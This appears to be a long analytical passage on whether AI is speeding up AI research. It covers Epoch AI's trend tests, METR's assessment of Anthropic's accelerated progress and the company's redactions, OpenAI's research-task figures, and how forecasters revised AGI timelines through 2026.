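| ECI gain from doubling algorithm quality | Assumed to be the same | Assumption, which Gundlach and colleagues' results put in doubt |
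| Ratio λ/β for AI | About 1 | Inferred from growth rates, assuming steady growth |
| λ and β separately | Growth rates give only the ratio | Assumption |
| Research effort gained per ECI point | Perhaps 2–9% | Rough guess from staff's own reports |
| How well thinking replaces experiments | Inconclusive | Assumption |
| Growth of parallelization technology | Barely studied | Assumption |
| Share of research tasks AI will do | Depends on future models | Assumption |

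Models fitted to the same history can produce either a singularity within six years or ordinary exponential growth, because their assumptions mostly concern what happens once AI does the research. Most of the measured numbers are past growth rates of inputs and algorithms.

AI companies could fill some of the gaps. For example, they haven't published how much they spend on running AI models for their own research. Cunningham and colleagues say the ideal test of whether compute is a bottleneck would give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, but this would be expensive. A company could instead ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, compute is not yet the main limit.

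## Whether the measured pace of AI progress has changed

If AI is already speeding up AI research a great deal, progress should be measurably faster than before. Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. It may have sped up again at Anthropic a year later, though outsiders can check only part of the evidence for that.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A flexible enough curve will fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

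| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Two lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant for each kind of model |
| Line with at most one break | Slope may change at a date the fit picks | Changes once or never |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
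| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

For time horizons, y is the logarithm of the horizon, so the single straight line means a constant doubling time, and any curve that gets steeper means a shrinking doubling time.

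For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the scores of later ones. It then refitted the curves with one more model included, predicted again, and repeated this until it had used all the data. The main measure of accuracy was the typical size of the error (the square root of the average squared error) over the next six months, a window Epoch AI had chosen beforehand.

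On three of the four measures, the single line did worse than curves with faster recent progress. The two lines predicted best across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The conclusion held whether Epoch AI counted only record-setting models or all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### A step more than a bend

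A quadratic or hyperbolic curve implies that progress was already speeding up before reasoning models existed and has kept speeding up since. Two straight lines imply that the pace changed only once, when a new kind of model arrived. The difference matters a lot for forecasts. For example, if a capability score rose by 7 points in one year and 14 in the next, it would rise by another 28 over the following two years if the pace then stayed constant, but by 49 if the pace kept increasing by 7 points each year.

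The test only mildly favours the step, because several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures. The two-line model also benefits from hindsight. In June 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a line to, and a forecaster had no particular reason to expect that they would need a separate line.

Later data support the step, though. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best ECI score rose in a straight line over the two years after the first reasoning models. If progress had been steadily accelerating, the score should have risen more in the second year than in the first. If progress comes from a series of techniques, as Ge and colleagues suggest, the next good one could still raise the pace again.

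Epoch AI is also cautious about the cause of the change. Over the same few months, companies began using much more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power to answer each question, and trained them to write out their reasoning. The data can't separate the effects of these changes. If the faster pace came mostly from expanding reinforcement learning while that was cheap, it may not last, as *METR Time Horizons* argued.

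### The measure that didn't speed up

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in pace.

The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, the two fields Marcus singled out as easy to check. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up.

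METR has since tried to measure some of that work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

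These results show that the models' judgment is still poor, but not how fast it is improving. If every model so far has failed to design a useful evaluation, the test can't distinguish a model that nearly succeeded from one that was nowhere close. To measure the rate of improvement, METR would need a test that today's models sometimes pass.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public benchmark data mostly cover models that companies have released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, also draws on data about unreleased models. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staffing, code output, spending on AI agents and internal estimates of algorithmic progress. METR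 took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Most of the METR team also judged, from all the evidence they had seen, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some of the team disagreed. The judgment covers only well-specified tasks, and those who made it said a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

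METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster. It attributed most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research. That would mean the use of AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, depending on whether one divides up the multiple or the extra progress. METR called this substantially uncertain and thought other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

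Anthropic's staff mostly used AI as an assistant. AI couldn't yet make very important contributions to the main parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions. METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would stop further progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in.

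### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this included the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details on bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can examine the AECI trend, but they largely have to trust METR about what caused the speed-up and about the lack of a bottleneck.

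Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticises a company's redactions.

Still, METR doesn't seem to have been looking for this result. In the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), thezvi says the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

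### The range around 1.9

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). When METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

The ratio of two slopes depends on how the scale is spaced, so the problem of units applies here too. Anthropic's newest models also get nearly full marks on many benchmarks, so their scores depend on a shrinking number of hard tasks.

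When METR added other developers' models to the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the narrower analysis may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Its other explanation was that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the broader analysis misleading. The two explanations lead to quite different conclusions about the pace at Anthropic, and the public data don't show which is right.

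The choice of comparison period could also make an earlier acceleration look like a new one. The period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Suppose reasoning doubled the pace of progress from then on, and the pace hasn't changed since. The average pace over the comparison period would be about 1.4 times the original, so the doubled pace afterward would look like a new acceleration of about 1.4 times. The jump that came with reasoning would raise the comparison period's average and make this apparent acceleration smaller. Anthropic also drew a single straight line through its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

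### How much faster research would have to be

METR thought beforehand that a doubling would be surprising, because much of AI progress comes from growing compute, and because extra research effort has diminishing returns.

In Cunningham and colleagues' industry-wide figures, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so compute supplies about 58% of progress on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms (including better training data) supply the other 42%. If the overall pace of progress doubled while compute grew as before, algorithms would have to improve 3.4 times as fast, or about 40-fold a year. If the pace rose by METR's lower figure of 1.3 times, they would have to improve about 6.5-fold a year, which is within the range of published estimates for the industry.

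If the exponent λ is 0.6, making algorithmic progress 3.4 times as fast takes about 7.6 times the research effort, even before allowing for research getting harder. Anthropic's mix of compute and algorithms may well differ from the industry's, but a full doubling without faster growth in compute would still require an extraordinary improvement in research. The material Anthropic removed includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would test this directly.

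### What staff say about their own speed

On average, Anthropic employees said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated it as very weak evidence, partly because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

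METR was already sceptical of such surveys. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

Code output is a more objective measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) inferred from this that coding agents more than double a researcher's effective output. He assumed that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which is doubtful when agents write it. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

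OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, according to the November 2026 update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below 12 times. People are probably better at weighing a trade than at guessing a multiple, but this trade was hypothetical.

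### A jump at Mythos Preview or a steeper line

Before METR's study, one could read Anthropic's record as a single jump. The trend line through the company's leading models up to Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored one point above the line, within the normal error.

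Opus 4.7 is weak evidence against an acceleration. It was less capable than Mythos Preview, and the trend is based on a company's best model at each date. It also came too soon after Mythos Preview to benefit much from any help that model gave Anthropic's researchers.

The jump itself is a bigger problem. The table shows the gain in points since October 2025 under each reading, assuming an old rate of 13.6 points a year.

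| Reading | Gain by April 2026 | Gain by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Old pace plus one jump of 5.8 points | 12.6 | 19.4 |
| 1.9 times the old pace | 12.9 | 25.8 |

In April, when Mythos Preview was the newest evidence, a one-time jump and a steeper trend predicted almost the same score. By October, their predictions differed by more than six points. A one-time jump would also make the year's average pace 1.4 times the old one, so later models are needed to distinguish it from a steeper trend.

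METR had three such models, none of them public. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. thezvi says that adding internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that a single jump is no longer a good explanation. Brinsa more cautiously says the new models make a lasting change more plausible.

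The cautious reading is better because three models from one company over about four months are little evidence, and METR saw the models' scores but didn't get to use the models themselves. Still, the AECI trend is better evidence of a lasting speed-up than it was in the spring. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that several forecasters moved their dates earlier within weeks.

### Anthropic's own position

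Anthropic has a safety threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said it hadn't reached this factor of two. Brinsa reports that in a private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

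METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

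Anthropic then changed its position. According to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites Gizmodo, the company told US financial regulators on 2 November that it might be approaching the threshold, and in a new version on 10 November it treated the threshold as reached. The new version came five days after METR's study and shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when a company has legal reasons to disclose every risk, so it is not independent confirmation.

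In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say how much AI was speeding up research. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis in the coming weeks.

### Catching up and spending more

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that Anthropic's progress has sped up but attributes much of the increase to catching up with other companies. A follower can improve faster than the leader because it knows what works. METR also says its estimate of 1.9 may be too high, partly because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If the old rate had been 20% higher, the estimate would drop to about 1.6. But catching up becomes a weaker explanation once a company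 is in front, and the fastest progress METR measured comes from Anthropic's newest models.

A related problem arises in industry-wide data. In the spring of 2026, Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether faster revenue growth showed that AI as a whole was accelerating. Anthropic's revenue had long grown about tenfold a year, much faster than OpenAI's. Suppose two companies start with equal revenue, and one grows tenfold a year while the other grows threefold. Their combined revenue grows 6.5-fold in the first year and 8.4-fold in the second, even though neither company has sped up, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

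Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This seems to conflict with METR's finding about training compute, but companies also spend on staff, experiments and AI agents. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up 62% in a month. Economists could reasonably credit the resulting progress either to AI or to more spending on chips.

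Hiring may also explain the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. That argument applies to a single burst of hiring, but a workforce that keeps growing could still explain a lasting acceleration. METR's 80% is also a subjective judgment, based partly on evidence nobody else can see.

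### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam's main criticism is that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. From the companies' own data, he estimates that AI completes 80% of tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark scores imply task lengths 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

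Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task. Naam notes that someone who already knows the code could be up to ten times faster, but even a tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

AI can lag on real tasks and still improve on them at the same pace as on benchmarks. If real tasks were always 33 times as hard for AI as benchmark tasks, their horizon would double just as often but lag by about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

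OpenAI published these estimates of how often agents complete research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula converts them into rough horizons if each row stands for the midpoint of its range. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of more than a year and a half.

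On these figures, the pace depends on the reliability required. At 50%, real research tasks have roughly followed the benchmark trend, though from a much lower level. At 80%, Naam seems to be right. But the 80% result requires extending the curve far below two hours and is very sensitive to small errors. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. Naam used more detailed data, so his estimate is probably more reliable than this one. Researchers may also give agents harder work of the same length as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

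An average success rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents, if researchers delegate more of the easier tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for running models.

Most of these measures can be expressed as doubling times. For index scores, the table's doubling times are based on the assumptions that five points equal one doubling and that AECI points are the same size as ECI points.

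| Measure | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| METR's suite, models since 2024 (January 2026 table) | 89 days |
| Best ECI score, September 2024 to September 2026 | About 130 days |
| Anthropic's AECI, old trend | About 135 days |
| Anthropic's AECI, at 1.9 times that pace | About 70 days |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success | About 150 days |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success | Over 500 days, very uncertain |

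A forecaster extending "the current trend" has to pick one of these. The two fastest are based on tasks with clear answers, and the 70-day figure comes from one company's internal models.

### AI assistance or a wider network

These data don't show whether better-connected research networks have sped up AI progress. METR divides the acceleration into a part due to AI and a part due to everything else, and each part would mix network effects with other causes. Gains from AI agents reading and reusing one another's results would be counted as due to AI, as would gains from engineers using AI to write code faster. The other part would include ideas from other laboratories, along with hiring and luck.

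The public examples mostly concern faster work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. In Jones's terms, they are testing more recipes, which doesn't require being connected to more people or knowing about more ideas.

If a wider network were speeding up the whole field, the best score from any company should have risen faster too. Up to September 2026, the ECI showed no such acceleration after the step to reasoning models. This is only moderate evidence, because the index doesn't cover unreleased models, and results from Anthropic's newest models may take months to reach anyone else.

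McCandlish said the reason for the redactions was that publishing what drives the speed-up could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, the flow of ideas between laboratories still matters, and secrecy is slowing some laboratories down. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial reason to make McCandlish's argument.

A company could separate the two effects by giving all its teams the same agents but letting only some agents search other teams' experiment logs. Liu and colleagues did something similar with ASCollab and found that connected agents produced more varied results. The same experiment at a company the size of Anthropic could test whether connecting agents makes models improve faster.

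## How forecasters revise timelines after major results

METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to thezvi, the forecaster Eli Lifland moved one of his median dates forward from about 2030 to 2027 within days. Whether such a large revision makes sense depends on how surprising METR's finding should have been.

### What a sound revision looks like

A result should move a forecast only as far as it was unexpected. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, makes this exact. For two rival possibilities:

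odds after = odds before × P(result if progress is accelerating) / P(result if the pace is steady)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI progress is accelerating and an 80% chance that the pace is steady. She then reads a report of a large speed-up. She thinks such a report is 50% likely if progress is accelerating and 4% likely if it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, progress would be accelerating in 200, and 100 of those would produce the report. The pace would be steady in the other 800, and 32 of those would produce it too. Progress would therefore be accelerating in 100 of the 132 situations that produce the report, so her estimate should rise from 20% to 76%.

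If the pace is so hard to measure that a steady pace would produce the same report 20% of the time, there would be 160 false alarms instead of 32, and her belief should rise only to 38%. METR's finding has this weakness. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) notes that the estimate changed a great deal when METR varied its assumptions.

A forecaster also shouldn't expect her next revision to raise or lower her probability on average. If she expects to give a higher probability in three months, on average, she should raise it now. In the first version of the example, the report has a 13% chance of appearing. If it doesn't appear, her belief should fall to 12%, because an acceleration would often have produced such a report. A small fall is more likely than a large rise, but weighted by their chances the two cancel out. Strictly, this applies to the probability of reaching a milestone by a fixed date.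 The median date, which forecasters usually quote, can still move a little in a predictable direction.

Disappointing results are also evidence, for the same reason. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a commenter on the forum post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025) observed that many people had moved their dates later because the model was an ordinary improvement. This revision was reasonable for anyone who had thought a leap quite likely.

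### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its dates in public several times and explained why. It became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes vastly superhuman. Its forecasts concern three main milestones:

- **Automated coder (AC):** an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
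- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An AC only has to write the code, while a SAR also needs what the group calls research taste, or skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were weakest at this. A SAR should therefore arrive later than an AC, so comparing an old date for one with a new date for the other misrepresents how much a forecaster has revised their timeline.

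| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
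| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Even in April 2025, no one in the AI 2027 group had 2027 as their median forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, though 2027 was still his mode, the single most likely year. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

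In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objects that The Guardian and others compared the mode of its earlier forecast with the medians of its newer ones, which made the revision look larger than it was.

The mode itself may have been too early. In the forum discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a commenter objects to building a scenario by repeatedly choosing the most likely next step. Suppose a scenario has five stages, each with a most likely length of three months but an average of six, because some stages take much longer. Adding up the most likely lengths gives 15 months, but if the lengths follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for this pattern, the most likely total is 27 months.

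### Later dates in December 2025

Both forecasters had already lengthened their timelines by the autumn. Lifland did so in July 2025 after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo followed in August after talking to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research.

In December the group replaced its model. With Lifland's middle estimates for every input, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding version of an AC, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks the five years down:

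| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| The leading company's compute and workforce grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as researchers | About 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly to do with time horizons | About 1 year |

Nearly all of this revision came from correcting the old model, which had left out diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. Only about 0.6 years came from observing that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

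一色 (2026), a Japanese technology editor, attributed the group's revised dates to power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply. But slower growth in compute explains less than one year of the five-year change, which came mostly from the group correcting its own mistakes.

Forecasters can allow for bugs in a model without knowing what they are. In April 2025, the model's date for a superhuman coder was late 2028, but Lifland gave 2030 to allow for errors that might make the model too fast. So when the group found such errors, his own date moved by only about two years.

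Kokotajlo did less well at this. He wrote in December that he had private information pointing to earlier dates, and that he expected to move his forecast earlier when he revisited it in one to three months. By the rule above, he should have moved it straight away. He may have wanted to see more before committing to a number, but waiting left his published median later than his best guess.

He did, however, say in advance that he would move his forecast earlier if time horizons kept growing at the same pace or AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. He also thought a slowdown within two years was more likely than not, because companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly.

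Setting a test in advance stops a forecaster from deciding afterwards what the evidence meant. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes such a test for Anthropic's prediction, which would count as false if AI is still obviously incapable of each of several feats, including almost fully automating AI research, by the start of July 2027. Its author expected the prediction to fail.

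### Earlier dates in April, little change in August

The slowdown hadn't come by April 2026, and both forecasters moved their AC medians earlier by about a year and a half. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give several reasons. They switched to METR's newer task suite, added recent models including Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

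A rough calculation shows how much these inputs matter. Going from a one-hour horizon to one working year (2,000 hours) takes 11 doublings, which is five years at 5.5 months per doubling, or three years and eight months at four months per doubling. At the faster rate, lowering the required horizon from three years to one saves another six months. The group's model doesn't assume a constant doubling time, so its figures differ.

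Three of these reasons rely on Opus 4.6, as a new data point, as support for the faster trend, and as grounds for the lower requirement. Its measured horizon and its practical usefulness are different pieces of evidence, but they aren't independent, and treating them as if they were risks revising timelines too much because of one release.

By August, the group had grown unhappy with relying on time horizons at all. Nobody knows which horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and small disagreements about the curve's shape lead to very different dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore add two other methods. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor U by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In its simple form, U − 1 doubles every D months, which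 gives:

months until AC = D · log₂((U at AC − 1)/(U now − 1))

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, uplift at AC at 20 and D at five months. These values imply 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The date is sensitive to current uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought selection had biased its figures downwards. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would add a year.

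When Kokotajlo put his numbers into the full model, all three methods gave nearly the same date for an AC, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people would be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but may still have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

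He also compared events with the predictions in *AI 2027*, which in August seemed to be coming true at 70–90% of the predicted speed. The April figure had been about 65%. Second Thoughts objected that this earlier figure came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift was at only 17% of its predicted level. A member of the group replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's predictions. Revenue is reasonable evidence of how useful AI is to customers, but only indirect evidence of how much AI speeds up research.

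The August medians moved by only about half a year, and the ranges around them were very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Brendan Halstead, forecasting for the first time, had a median of January 2029. All three also made clear that their dates assumed development would go as fast as technically feasible, which some of them had not consistently done before. If governments or companies choose to slow down, a later arrival won't show that these forecasts were wrong.

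### A superhuman researcher in 2027

METR's report shifted the group's forecasts much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from it that using AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo's forecast, the fastest of the group's model-based forecasts, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. All the members now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

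They tried several ways of dating a SAR:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste, assuming AI progress keeps its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
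| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The second row is a linear extrapolation that assumes no further acceleration from automation, and even that now gives 2027. Whether progress is steady or accelerating explains only part of the five to seven months between the first two rows, because the AI in the first row's simulations also usually has better research taste in September 2026. But the linear extrapolation uses the pace since October 2025, which METR thinks is about twice the earlier pace. A forecaster who doubts that this speed-up was real or will last has no reason to extrapolate from it.

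The February date is the least convincing. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's result assumes that the result has no measurement error, and it relies on the few matching simulations from a model that had just been badly wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later, because the speed-up would then have been growing more slowly. They investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

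In August, the group gave a speed-up of that size a 4% probability. Starting from that prior, METR's report should raise the probability to only 34% with the lower error rate from the invented example, or 9% with the higher one. To believe the report, the group had to conclude that 4% had been far too low. That was a reasonable conclusion about a new and largely untested model, but it means the November revision partly corrected an earlier mistake.

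thezvi makes this complaint about many of the people who changed their dates. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up in its progress at 1.5 or more. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Having taken the companies' statements seriously earlier, thezvi moved only a little in November. He puts a SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, so he is now less confident of that date than the people he criticises for moving late.

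His criticism is only partly fair. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its progress, so an outside team with access to internal data is a better source than the company alone. Someone who had discounted Anthropic's claims could rightly revise their timeline when METR largely confirmed those claims.

Forecasters who update too slowly tend to revise in the same direction several times in a row. Lifland moved his AGI median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. He then moved it later twice, and in 2026 he moved it earlier three times. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, so few changes of direction would happen about one time in eleven. This is mild evidence that he has tended to react late in both directions, but the test is crude, because a sound forecaster can make several small moves one way and one large move the other.

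### Surveys, platforms and panels

Most other published timelines come from groups, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research project that surveys scientists with papers at leading AI conferences, asked when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047. It also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the median was 2116. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording. According to the AI Futures Project, answers also changed a great deal depending on whether respondents were given a year and asked for a probability, or given a probability and asked for a year.

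Forecasts also depend on who answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people recruited through the newsletter and social media of the website AI Digest. The survey used much the same definition as AI Impacts' first question, and half the respondents expected such machines by 2030. Most were early in their careers, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

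Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has two well-known questions. The easier one requires a single "weakly general" system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well on school mathematics and a reasoning test, and learn a classic video game. The harder one adds a tougher Turing test and the assembly of a model car. In 2020, Lifland's median forecast for the easier question was 2041.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

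| Source | Milestone | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Better than people at every task | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation automatable | The same | 2116 |
| AI Digest readers, start of 2025 | Better and cheaper than people at every task | None | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | None | August 2028 |
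| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals | Arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
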